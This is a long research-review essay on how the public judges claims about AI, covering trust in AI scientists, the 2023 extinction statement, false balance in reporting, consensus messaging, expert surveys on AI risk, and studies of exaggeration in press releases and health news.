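If the pattern holds for AI, the best source to correct a claim is one that gains nothing from the correction. An inflated claim about a product is best corrected by the company that made the claim, or failing that, by an independent tester. A rival's chief scientist may convince few people, even with a perfect understanding of the product. The company is a bad choice to correct a claim that dismisses its model, because its demonstration that the model can do the job looks like advertising. A former sceptic who has tested the model would be better.

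The content of the correction matters too. Ecker and Antonio point out that bare denials work poorly, and Hey and colleagues note that retractions work better when they supply another explanation. Telling readers that the model had already seen the test questions should therefore do more to correct their belief in an inflated benchmark score than telling them only that the score was wrong.

### How far people trust AI scientists

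Americans trust AI scientists less than they trust other scientists. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed thousands of Americans between 2023 and 2025. According to ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts*, AI scientists scored 2.97 for trustworthiness on a five-point scale, compared with about 3.6 for both climate scientists and scientists in general. They scored 2.79 for being unbiased, compared with at least 3.24 for the other two groups.

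AI scientists scored worst on unintended consequences, at about 2.3, compared with 2.99 for climate scientists and about 2.9 for scientists in general. The ratings hardly changed between 2024 and 2025. Political ideology explained 2–7% of the variation in views of AI science, compared with 31% for climate science, so this distrust isn't mainly partisan.

Some respondents may have been expressing fear of the technology more than doubt about anyone's honesty. The survey also doesn't measure trust in AI companies well, because "AI scientists" includes university professors as well as company employees. Someone who thinks AI scientists are careless about consequences might still believe one who warns that AI is dangerous.

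### The 2023 extinction statement

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* reported that more than 350 people signed it. They included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI; Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI; Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer; Dario Amodei of Anthropic; and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

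Because the list was so mixed, reporters could choose whom to present as the speaker. Popular Science called the statement Big Tech's warning in its headline and credited a group including "AI's leading minds" in the line below. Readers have a reason to look for a motive if they see only "Big Tech," and to defer if they see only "leading minds."

It isn't obvious whether a company head who signs such a statement is speaking against the company's interest. Warning that the company's product could end civilisation admits a danger, but it might also impress an investor by implying that the product is powerful. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Popular Science that the statement was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm", and argued that it distracted the public and regulators from present harms, such as exploited labour and stolen data. The media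 theorist Douglas Rushkoff called it a form of bluffing. On this view, signing one sentence commits nobody to anything, makes the technology look powerful, and draws attention away from the faults of current products.

Most leaders of the largest technology firms, though, played down the risk of extinction, which suggests that talking about it doesn't help sell technology. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told *Wired* in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped in 2018. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that train large AI models, compared AI to a microwave oven in *The New Yorker*.

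This is good evidence against an industry-wide campaign to spread fear, but weaker evidence about the people who signed, because firms have different interests. A young company that needs to raise billions may profit from a dramatic story that would only alarm an established firm's customers and regulators. The executives who dismissed the risk also had something to gain, which is a reason to discount their reassurance too.

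In February 2015, months before OpenAI's launch, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By November 2023 he was saying he didn't think everyone would go extinct. He may have dropped the warnings once they had served their purpose, softened them under pressure from investors and regulators, or changed his mind.

If the warnings were marketing, they may not have worked on the public. The Capital Brief opinion piece *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* argues that AI company founders now seem baffled that people took them at their word. Investors and business customers may have reacted differently.

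The accusation of marketing is least convincing against people who gave something up to speak. Hinton announced at the start of May 2023 that he was leaving Google, saying he wanted to discuss AI's dangers without considering the effect on the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his wealth. OpenAI later said it wouldn't take the shares.

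Researchers who leave their jobs and take their worries to reporters may still gain a reputation or a new job from their warnings. They are also a self-selected group, since researchers who leave without worries have little reason to call a reporter.

Comparing executives' public statements with their private ones, such as emails that emerge in court, would give better evidence about their motives. If the warnings are marketing, the private versions should be calmer, and the public ones should cluster around fundraising and product launches. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that many people in the field expressed such concerns privately, but he had an interest in the statement's success. If the fear is sales talk, employees who leave should also express less of it once they have sold their shares.

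Executives who really fear the technology should also make some sacrifices, such as delaying a profitable model or supporting binding rules for their own company. OpenAI fell short of this standard in 2024, when it joined Google and Meta in opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have set safety requirements for developers of the most powerful models. Still, someone can fear AI and also think a particular bill is bad.

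Even if the executives were proven sincere, the knowledge bias that Eagly, Wood and Chaiken described would remain. People who start AI companies are more likely than most to believe that AI will become enormously powerful, and they would say so sincerely whether or not they were right.

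## What do readers conclude when the news shows experts disagreeing?

Reporters often handle a doubtful claim by quoting someone who rejects it. If a chief executive says AI will do most of an accountant's work by 2028, the reporter finds a professor who says it won't. Readers then learn that experts disagree, and they may revise their estimate of how many relevant experts agree, which is called perceived consensus.

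Readers' revised estimate can be badly wrong when the news creates false balance, which means giving two sides similar space when expert opinion or evidence is lopsided. Climate change is the usual example. About 97% of climate scientists accept that humans are causing it, yet many news reports have paired one of them with one sceptic. Grimes (2019) writes in *A dangerous balancing act* that false balance usually comes from an effort to avoid bias, and quotes the journalist Boyce Rensberger, who held that balance in science reporting means giving each side weight in proportion to the evidence.

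### Quotations against a count

One remedy is to print both quotations and add how many experts are on each side. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether that is enough. In the main experiment, 393 Americans each read one statement that a panel of economists from leading US universities had voted on, and saw what percentage of the panel agreed, disagreed or was uncertain. Some also saw short comments from one economist who agreed and one who disagreed.

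The economists were nearly unanimous on two of the four statements. For example, 93% agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than rules on cars' fuel economy, and 2% disagreed. They were split on the other two. For instance, 38% agreed that a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, and 36% disagreed.

Where the economists were nearly unanimous, people who read the two comments thought the panel agreed less, and were less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. Where the economists were split, the comments made little difference to perceived agreement. It didn't matter much whether people saw the percentages before or after the comments.

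The distortion was clearest when Koehler asked for a general impression of how much the economists agreed. When he asked how many of 20 further economists would agree with the statement, the effect was too weak to distinguish from chance. People may have remembered the percentages and still felt the question was contested.

Koehler found a similar pattern with films. People saw how many good, mixed and bad reviews each of ten unnamed films had received, and estimated its overall score. When they also saw extracts from the best and worst reviews, their estimates differed less between acclaimed and mediocre films. The effect was about 0.3 standard deviations in two versions of the experiment, and about 0.6 in a third, where people had to rate each extract first. News readers may be more like the third group, because quotations tend to attract more attention than a background sentence about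 the majority.

It isn't clear why this happens. People may fail to allow for how the quotations were chosen, or seeing experts disagree may leave them generally unsure. Koehler didn't test scientific topics, and the earlier research he reviews is mixed. In one of those studies, a comment from a disagreeing expert had no reliable effect on how certain readers thought the science was.

### Can a statement about the majority repair the damage?

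*When Fairness is Flawed* (Imundo and Rapp, 2021) reports three experiments on climate change. Reading a contrarian view lowered perceived consensus, even when the mainstream view was also presented and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. Perceived consensus did not drop among people who then read a statement about where the weight of evidence lay, and some of their beliefs moved closer to the scientific view.

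This is compatible with Koehler's result. Everyone in his experiments was told how many experts took each side, and he measured how much the quotations still distorted their impressions. Imundo and Rapp measured how much it helps people who have read a contrarian to be told what most experts think. A reporter who quotes both sides should therefore say where most experts stand, but leaving out a fringe view may work better still.

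Showing audiences that most experts agree seems to work less well than telling them so. In *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020), 887 people, mostly German students, watched a mock television debate about vaccination against an invented disease. Some saw three supporters of the vaccine face three opponents, and others saw five supporters face one. The researchers found no evidence that the five-to-one panel reduced the harm the opponents did to viewers' attitudes, even when all the guests spoke. A short written warning about false balance before the debate did reduce that harm.

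Viewers of the five-to-one panel may not have realised that the split reflected the balance of scientific opinion. Viewers of a programme with five AI researchers and one dissenter might miss this too, unless the presenter explained the choice.

### Who is disagreeing?

Imundo and Rapp found that a contrarian's expertise made no difference to the damage, but readers do seem to consider expertise on less familiar topics. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 105 Australian psychology students, 110 people recruited online from many countries, and 105 Australians recruited online. Each person read 16 invented news items of about 50 words, based on real headlines from *Science* and *Nature*. In each item, one scientist made a claim and another called the findings "debatable".

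The researchers varied the objector's field and whether the objector had a vested interest, but kept the objector's title the same. For example, an evolutionary ecologist in one version became a microbiologist in another, and an objector might work for a maker of weight-loss pills instead of a university.

Readers in all three samples believed the original claim less when the objector worked in the relevant field, by 0.3 to 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The objector's vested interest affected belief only among the students, who believed the claim about 0.4 points more when the objector had something to gain. The paper's abstract contradicts its results section, which reports that the vested interest also affected the students' trust in the original scientist.

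The third experiment helps explain why the objector's vested interest had so little effect. van Antwerpen and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions about the objector in each item. On average, people answered 13.9 of 16 questions about expertise correctly, and 12.0 of 16 about vested interest. Someone who knew half the answers and guessed the rest would score about 12. People did trust an objector with a vested interest less, by one point out of ten. But they didn't believe the original claim more, as they should have if the objection had become less credible.

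These samples are small, but the design partly makes up for that. Each of the 105 people judged all 16 items, which produced 1,680 belief ratings and let the researchers compare each person's ratings across items. The effect of the objector's field also appeared in three different samples, so it is probably real.

The null results for vested interest are less certain. Van Antwerpen and colleagues chose their minimum sample to detect an effect they called small but that is medium to large by the usual conventions, so they could easily have missed a weak effect of vested interest. All three experiments also used the same 16 items, and every item included an objection, so they can't show how much the objection itself reduced belief.

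An affiliation is also a subtle cue. Barnes and colleagues found that disclosing a researcher's paid consultancy in a separate sentence greatly reduced belief in the researcher's claim. When an AI researcher dismisses a rival company's model, readers are more likely to take the researcher's employer into account if the story spells out what the researcher has to gain.

### Telling readers what most experts think

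Consensus messaging tells people what share of experts agree, typically that 97% of climate scientists think humans are changing the climate. *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015) proposed the gateway belief model to explain how such messages might work. In this model, a message raises perceived consensus, which strengthens people's own belief and worry, which in turn increase their support for action. Misinformation may work the same way in reverse. In a study reported in *New evidence for the Gateway (mis)Belief Model* (Dolan, 2025), brief exposure to climate misinformation lowered perceived consensus, and belief tended to fall with it.

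The first step of the model has good support. The preprint *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* concludes that the messages do correct misperceptions. It addresses the objection that someone who writes down 97% just after reading "97%" might only be remembering the number.

The evidence is weaker that changing people's estimate of expert agreement also changes their own beliefs or support for action. Rode, Iqbal and colleagues (2021), in *Using a News Article to Convey Climate Science Consensus Information*, had 1,048 Americans read a news article about climate change raising the price of beer, the same article with the scientific consensus mentioned near the end, or a one-line consensus statement. A control group answered the questions before reading anything. On average, both the control group and readers of the plain article thought 81% of climate scientists agreed that humans cause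 global warming. The average was 85% for readers of the article that mentioned the consensus and 86% for readers of the one-line statement. None of the texts detectably changed people's belief in climate change, the harm they expected from it or their support for action.

A sentence late in an article did about as well as a message on its own, which is partly good news for reporters. But participants had to stay on the article's page for at least a minute, and many real readers would never reach that sentence. Participants also started with a high estimate, which left little room for change. A pilot study with 472 students had found some effect on belief in climate change, but none on support for action.

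Rode and colleagues did find a significant indirect effect on all three attitudes. This effect combines an estimate of how much the message raised perceived consensus with an estimate of how much stronger each attitude was among people who perceived more consensus. Random assignment supports only the first estimate. People who already believe in climate change may be more inclined to think that scientists agree, which would produce an indirect effect even if the message changed nobody's attitudes.

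The same caution applies to the closest test on AI. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments. Consensus messages about socially beneficial AI raised perceived consensus, which was linked to more favourable beliefs and more hope. Through those beliefs and that hope, the messages increased support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness of it. The effect through beliefs was stronger among people who doubted that scientists work together effectively, while the effect through hope was stronger among people who thought they do. Support for beneficial AI is an attitude, so these experiments don't establish that a consensus message would change anyone's belief about what an AI system can do.

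People also draw conclusions about the experts themselves from how much they agree. In *Learning from and about scientists*, Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024) asked 2,545 Americans to imagine that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed that humans are causing climate change, and to give their own beliefs at each level. Among the 847 people who received no other information, each extra percentage point of agreement raised belief in human-caused climate change by 0.24 points out of 100, and also raised ratings of both the skill and the bias of the scientists who agreed.

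Scientists might agree because they are good at finding the truth or because they all lean the same way. Consensus raised belief more among people who inferred that the scientists were skilled. Inferences about the scientists accounted for 45% of the effect of consensus on belief in the main sample, but 40% and 9% in two further samples, so their importance is uncertain.

Orchinik and colleagues report that for about a quarter of people, belief fell on average as expert agreement rose. When agreement went from 97% to 99%, 54% of all participants lowered their belief. Imprecise answers may explain much of this, because the average trend predicts a rise of only half a point for that increase.

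If people reason the same way about AI, some readers may think AI researchers agree because they are skilled, and others may think they agree because they share a stake in the industry. The second view could be common, since Americans in the Annenberg surveys rated AI scientists as more biased than climate scientists.

### How far AI researchers disagree

Reporters can say how many experts hold each view only if someone has polled them, and the results of AI polls depend heavily on the question and on who was asked. One disputed question is whether current methods can lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites a poll of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of whom thought that scaling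 up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 27% thought existing methods could produce AGI, which he defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Both polls predate the advances of 2026, and the balance of opinion may have shifted since.

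Experts also disagree about how dangerous AI is. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 people who had written AI papers, and 9% thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits. Asked for their biggest worry, 3% named a threat to humanity's existence, 11% malicious use and 9% misinformation. But Field cites a survey of thousands of researchers by the research group AI Impacts, in which roughly 40% put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%.

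A reporter could use these surveys to write that almost no AI researchers fear extinction, or that four in ten see a serious chance of catastrophe. The samples differ, but the figures don't have to conflict, because a researcher can think there is a 15% chance of catastrophe and still worry most about misuse that is already happening.

Researchers may even give answers that seem to conflict in the same survey. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements.

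The table gives Field's results for four statements. The group figures are averages on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | All who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
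| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

Safety researchers responded to the first three statements very differently from the other two groups. There were only about ten of them, though, and most came from the fellowship programme where Field worked. About 90% of the people Field contacted didn't reply.

Because of this gap, it matters who counts as an expert, which researchers also dispute. Field found that the least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. He thinks this lack of knowledge affects how people judge the risk. But people who worry about AI also have more reason to learn such terms.

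O'Donovan and colleagues object to treating AI researchers as forecasters, and criticise a 2023 survey for assuming that these researchers have privileged knowledge of where the technology is heading. Their own broad sample includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study its effects. Someone who counts only people who train large models as experts would discount many of the sample's answers, and someone who thinks the question is mainly about society would want even more social scientists.

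### When two opposed quotations are fair

Two opposed quotations give a fair picture if researchers are divided on the exact question and many others share each speaker's view. Researchers seem to be divided in this way on whether the catastrophic risks of AI are overstated. Koehler's results for economic statements on which experts were split suggest that opposed quotations do little to distort readers' perception of expert consensus in such cases.

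Quoting only the two most extreme experts in a divided field can mislead readers. Field contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who puts it at effectively zero. Readers who see only these two estimates might settle on something near 50%. About six in ten respondents to the AI Impacts survey put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or less. Reporters could quote both men, but they should also report where most researchers' estimates fall.

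News stories sometimes pair quotations that don't conflict. One researcher may say that AI could become uncontrollable within decades, and another that today's chatbots make elementary mistakes. Both may be right, but a reader who sees the two statements side by side will probably conclude that experts disagree about the danger.

Quoting one expert on each side also misleads readers when most experts agree, as they did in the poll on scaling up current approaches. Reporters should give the count, along with its date and the minority's reasons. Climate scientists agree about what decades of measurements show, whereas the poll's respondents were forecasting a technology that changes from month to month. A new result could quickly make the majority view out of date.

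Quoting experts on both sides is least appropriate when someone can check the claim. If an independent tester has given an AI system a set of company accounts and published its error rate, a professor's general doubt about machines doing accountancy isn't an opposing result. The professor would be worth quoting on whether the accounts were typical or whether the system had been trained on them.

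## Does exaggeration in press releases reach the news and its readers?

Most of the experiments described so far changed the description of the speaker but kept the claim the same. In real news the claim often changes too, sometimes before any reporter sees it, because many science stories start with a press release from a university or journal. In research on press releases, exaggeration means a statement stronger than the one in the underlying paper. An exaggeration in a release misleads the public only if news stories repeat it and readers believe it. Researchers have tested both steps, almost entirely in health and medicine.

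Press releases supply credentials as well as claims. *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news* (Bossema, Burger and colleagues, 2019) found that 99% of 462 health-related releases from British universities quoted someone, nearly always an author of the study, and that 64% of the resulting news stories copied a quotation from the release. An exaggeration can therefore come with a scientist's name and university already attached. The interview study *UK science press officers, professional vision and the generation of expectations* (Samuel, Williams and Gardner, 2015) describes press officers who see quotations as a place for elaboration rather than facts, a convention readers may not know about.

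### Comparing the paper, the release and the story

Suppose a paper reports that people under more stress drink more wine, and a newspaper reports that wine causes stress. The reporter may have introduced the causal claim, or it may already have been in the press release. To find out which is more common, *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases that 20 leading universities issued in 2011 with the original papers and with 668 news stories.

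They looked for three kinds of exaggeration:

- advice to readers that was more direct than any in the paper
- a causal claim that was stronger than the paper's, when the study had found only a correlation
- a conclusion about people that the paper didn't draw, when the research was on animals, cells or computer simulations

The researchers graded causal claims on a seven-step scale that included, in ascending order, "associated with", "linked to", "might increase", "can increase" and, at the top, "increases". They counted a press release or news story as exaggerated if the claim in its headline and first two sentences ranked higher than any in the paper's abstract or discussion.

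| Kind of exaggeration | Releases exaggerated | Stories exaggerated if the release was | Stories exaggerated if the release wasn't | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 (3.5–12) |
| Causal claims | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 (7.6–51) |
| Conclusions about people | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56 (15–211) |

Although the odds ratio was 56, exaggeration was about nine times as common in stories based on exaggerated releases as in other stories. The ratio is also imprecise, because only 19 exaggerated releases of that kind led to any news, but the pattern is clear. When a release didn't exaggerate the paper's findings, more than 80% of the stories didn't either.

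Most of the exaggeration in this sample was already in the press releases, although reporters get most of the blame for hype. Scientists share the responsibility, since universities usually draft releases with them and don't issue a release without their approval.

Two further studies tested whether the pattern holds elsewhere. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) examined 534 releases from leading journals, including *The Lancet*, *Science* and *Nature*. Exaggeration was less common than in the university releases, at 23% for advice and 21% for causal claims. The link with the news remained for causal claims, which 80% of stories exaggerated when the release did and 26% when it didn't. For advice, the figures were 46% and 25%.

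*The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) examined 348 releases from the same universities, issued in 2014 and 2015. Stories contained exaggerated causal claims 82% of the time after an exaggerated release and 16% of the time after an accurate one, almost identical to the original results. The figures for exaggerated conclusions about people, 72% and 9%, were also similar to the original ones. But the link for advice disappeared, with stories containing exaggerated advice slightly less often after an exaggerated release (49%) than after an accurate one (60%).

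Bratton and colleagues suspect that their definition of exaggerated advice was at fault. If a study links chocolate to a lower risk of disease, a responsible reporter might add that readers shouldn't overindulge. The coding rules count this as exaggeration because the paper gave no such advice, even though the warning is the opposite of hype. The evidence on causal claims is the most reliable and the most relevant to what people believe.

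### Exaggeration that starts in the paper

These studies use the paper as their baseline, so they miss exaggeration in the paper itself, which is common. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* (Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues, 2012) followed 41 medical trials from abstract to news. The researchers defined spin as a presentation, intentional or not, that makes a treatment seem better than the results justify. They found it in 41% of the abstracts, 46% of the releases and 51% of the news items. Of the 17 abstracts with spin, 16 led to releases and news items with the same spin. Only three of the other 24 led to a release that added some.

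Those 16 releases weren't exaggerated by the press-release definition, because they matched their papers. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) similarly estimated that 40% of 168 papers with only correlational evidence already made causal claims.

One large computer analysis of science news seems to contradict all this. The University of Michigan announced it in *Study shows journalists tend to temper—not exaggerate—scientific claims* (2022). According to Poynter, a journalism institute, the researchers compared hundreds of thousands of papers and articles and concluded that journalists often understate findings. Reporters may, for example, write "roughly" instead of giving an exact number.

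The two results are compatible. A reporter can make a number less precise by changing "32.7%" to "roughly a third" and still write in the same sentence that wine causes stress. An average over many kinds of statement could easily hide exaggeration of the few that readers care about most.

### Does exaggeration win more coverage?

Press officers might exaggerate because they expect it to attract reporters. In the 2014 study, 57% of releases with exaggerated causal claims led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others. The gap was also about 7 percentage points for the other two kinds of exaggeration, and chance could explain all three. The later British studies didn't show a clear advantage either. Among journal releases, 34% of those with exaggerated advice got coverage, compared with 53% of the others.

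Exaggeration may still give a press release a small advantage in getting coverage. Across the three studies, exaggerated releases got more coverage in seven of the eight comparisons, though mostly by small margins. Bratton and colleagues describe a Dutch study of 129 releases in which exaggerated ones were 1.5 times as likely to make the news, with a confidence interval from 1.02 to 2.04. None of these studies can show what would have happened if the same release had gone out without the exaggeration. Press officers may exaggerate most when a finding is dull, or when it's so exciting that it would have made the news anyway.

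A caveat is a statement in a release or story about what the evidence does not show. For example, it might say that people with high vitamin D levels may simply be healthier in general. Sumner and colleagues studied caveats in their combined set of 996 university and journal releases. Only 14% of the relevant releases had a caveat about causal claims. Those releases got more coverage than the ones without a caveat (63% compared with 47%), although they may have differed in other ways.

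News stories were also more likely to include a caveat about causal claims when the press release had one (46%, compared with 10% when it didn't). Reporters seem to leave out caveats mainly because press releases don't include any.

### A trial that rewrote press releases

The studies so far are correlational, so they don't establish whether press releases influence the news. Some findings may be easy to exaggerate, and a press officer and a reporter might exaggerate the same paper independently. Researchers have to change the releases to test whether they affect the coverage.

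Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, did this with nine British press offices, which sent them 312 releases just before issuing them. The researchers randomly assigned each release to one of four groups:

- In one group, they suggested wording that matched the evidence: "may" or "linked to" for correlations, and direct causal language for experiments.
- In another, they suggested a sentence on whether this type of study could establish a cause.
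- In a further group, they suggested both changes.
- In the control group, they suggested an irrelevant change, such as "drink" for "beverage".

The press offices could accept, edit or reject the suggestions. The researchers then collected 2,257 news stories, and the people who classified them didn't know which group each release had been in.

The table's "suggested" columns compare the groups as randomised, while the "issued" columns compare releases by what they contained when they went out, regardless of group.

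| Share of news with... | Change suggested | Not suggested | Issued with it | Issued without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a headline that matched the evidence | 56% | 52% | 60% | 32% |
| a main claim that matched the evidence | 62% | 60% | 67% | 39% |
| a statement about whether the study showed a cause | 15% | 10% | 20% | under 1% |

Among the randomised comparisons, only the four-point difference in headlines was statistically significant. The differences in the last two columns are much larger, but they are correlational, because press offices decided which releases ended up with cautious wording.

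The randomised comparison was weak because the groups received similar treatment in practice. Press offices rejected many of the suggestions, and many of their drafts were already cautious. When the researchers had suggested changes, about 76% of release headlines matched the evidence, compared with 70% of the others. A four-point change in news headlines is sizeable next to a six-point change in the releases. The effect also reached the headlines, which is encouraging because many people read no further.

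The result for caveats is similar. They appeared in about 40% of releases where the researchers had suggested them and 17% of the others. If one in five stories repeats a caveat from its press release, as the last two columns suggest, the share of stories with a caveat should rise by about five points. It did, but the rise could also have been due to chance.

In *Examining exaggerated claims in science communication*, Bratton (2018) gave journalism students different versions of the same press releases and asked them to write news articles. The content of the articles didn't vary with the wording of the releases. Bratton suspects that the students treated the task as coursework, whereas a working reporter has a deadline and more reason to copy. Releases probably influence the news, since reporters are known to read and copy them, but there is little direct experimental evidence that they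 do.

In the trial, neither suggesting more accurate claims nor suggesting caveats detectably reduced news coverage. News outlets covered 55% of releases both with and without suggestions for more accurate claims. They covered 53% of releases with suggested caveats and 56% of those without.

Press offices can also change without a trial. Bratton and colleagues (2020) found that the share of releases with causal overstatements fell from 28% in the first half of 2014 to 13% in the first half of 2015, just after the original study had attracted wide publicity. The publicity may have helped, or 2014 may have been an unusually bad year. Overstatement in the news fell from 30% to 20%, but the change wasn't significant. Even perfect releases wouldn't eliminate the problem, because about 15% of stories overstated the evidence when the release hadn't.

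### Does quoting an independent expert help?

A reporter who doubts a release can ask an expert who didn't work on the study. Bossema and colleagues give the example of a BBC story on chocolate and heart disease that quoted a dietician from a heart charity. The dietician pointed out that the study hadn't explored what in chocolate could help, and that people who want a healthier heart have better places to start.

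Such quotations were rare. Bossema and colleagues combined the 668 British stories with 185 Dutch ones from 2015 and found that only 7.5% of the British stories and 7.0% of the Dutch ones had a new quotation from an independent expert. Editors at the newspapers they contacted had all said it was important to quote one or two such experts.

Causal exaggeration was less common in stories with an independent expert (13%) than in the others (28%), with an odds ratio of 2.6 (confidence interval 1.1 to 6.3). But the 13% was six of 46 stories, and if one more of the 46 had contained exaggeration, the difference would not have been significant.

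Even if the difference is real, the expert may not have caused it. Reporters who take the time to call an outsider may also be more careful with their own wording. But stories with any new quotation, usually from the study's own authors, were exaggerated about as often as stories without one (28% and 26%). Getting a new quotation doesn't seem to go with greater accuracy by itself, so perhaps it matters whom the reporter calls.

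The label "independent expert" can also mislead. Bossema and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a quarter of outside commentators in the news lacked relevant academic or clinical expertise, and a third of the comments involved a financial conflict of interest. They also cite an experiment on cancer news by Jensen (2008), in which readers trusted both the researchers and the journalist more when the researchers raised their study's limitations themselves, but less when an outsider did. This fits the evidence that speakers gain credibility by arguing against their own interest, and suggests that scientists are unlikely to lose trust by including caveats in their own releases.

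### What spin does to belief

Exaggeration in the news would do little harm if readers discounted it. *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news* (Boutron, Haneef and colleagues, 2019) tested whether they do. The researchers took 30 real news stories about drug treatments that contained spin and rewrote each one without it. Ten were about laboratory or animal research, ten about early non-randomised trials in people, and ten about larger randomised trials.

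Each trial had 300 participants from a large online community of patients and carers. Each participant read one story and then rated, from 0 to 10, how likely the treatment was to benefit patients.

| Type of research in the story | With spin | Without spin | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory or animal | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.7 (1.0–2.3) |
| Early trials in people | 7.6 | 5.8 | 1.8 (1.0–2.5) |
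| Randomised trials | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 (1.4–3.2) |

These effects are large, roughly 0.7 to 0.9 standard deviations. By contrast, the expert label in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues raised support for a policy by about one point out of 100. The two experiments differ too much to compare directly, but they suggest that a reader's belief depends more on how strongly a story states its claim than on a generic label for whoever made it.

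Readers who saw spin also rated treatments about equally whether the evidence came from animal studies or randomised trials. If anything, they were slightly more hopeful about the animal research, even though very few drugs that work in animals reach patients.

The trials probably overstate the effect of ordinary exaggeration. Boutron and colleagues chose heavily spun stories, and when they rewrote them, they both toned down the claims and added warnings, for instance that fewer than 1% of drugs tested on animals or cells win approval for patients. They also changed or deleted interviews with researchers or other experts in 18 of the 30 stories, so some of the difference may come from what those people said.

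The participants were unusual too. The researchers sent about 81,000 invitations to get 900 participants, most of whom were women over 50. Participants gave their ratings straight after reading, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted or whether it would have changed their behavior.

Training reduces the effect of spin but doesn't eliminate it. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature*, a review, describes an earlier trial in which cancer researchers read abstracts with or without spin. Spin raised their rating of the treatment's benefit by 0.71 points, less than half its effect on patients. Abstracts give more detail about the study than news stories do, so part of this difference may come from the text rather than the training.

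### Causal wording and caveats

Most exaggeration in press releases is subtler than the spin in these trials, and often consists of a single verb. The 2020 study by Bratton and colleagues draws on research by Adams and colleagues (2017) into how readers understand such wording in headlines. Readers consistently treated "causes" and "can cause" as stronger than other phrases, but didn't consistently rank "might cause", "linked to" and "associated with" against one another.

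A release that changes "associated with" to "might cause" counts as exaggeration on the original seven-step scale, but readers may not notice the difference. When researchers re-analysed the 2011 releases using only the distinctions readers make, the share that overstated a causal claim fell from 33% to about 19%, but the link between releases and news remained.

Readers infer a cause even when the verb is careful. In the experiments in *Causal implicatures from correlational statements* (Gershman and Ullman, 2023), people took "X is associated with an increased risk of Y" to mean that X causes Y. This reading seems natural, since readers may see no other reason to mention the association. A writer who wants readers to doubt that X causes Y probably has to state the doubt in a caveat.

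Many writers worry that caveats confuse or bore readers. Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019) tested this in a series of experiments, reported in *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*. In the first, 164 people read nine short science stories. Some stories had no caveat, some had a general caveat that more research was needed, and some had a specific caveat that also gave a reason. One group rated how confident the researchers seemed, and another rated how interesting the stories were, both from 0 to 100.

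The general caveat lowered perceived confidence by about 14 points (0.9 standard deviations) and the specific one by about 19 points (1.2 standard deviations). Neither changed interest by as much as half a point. In another experiment, 99 people found the stories equally easy to understand with and without caveats.

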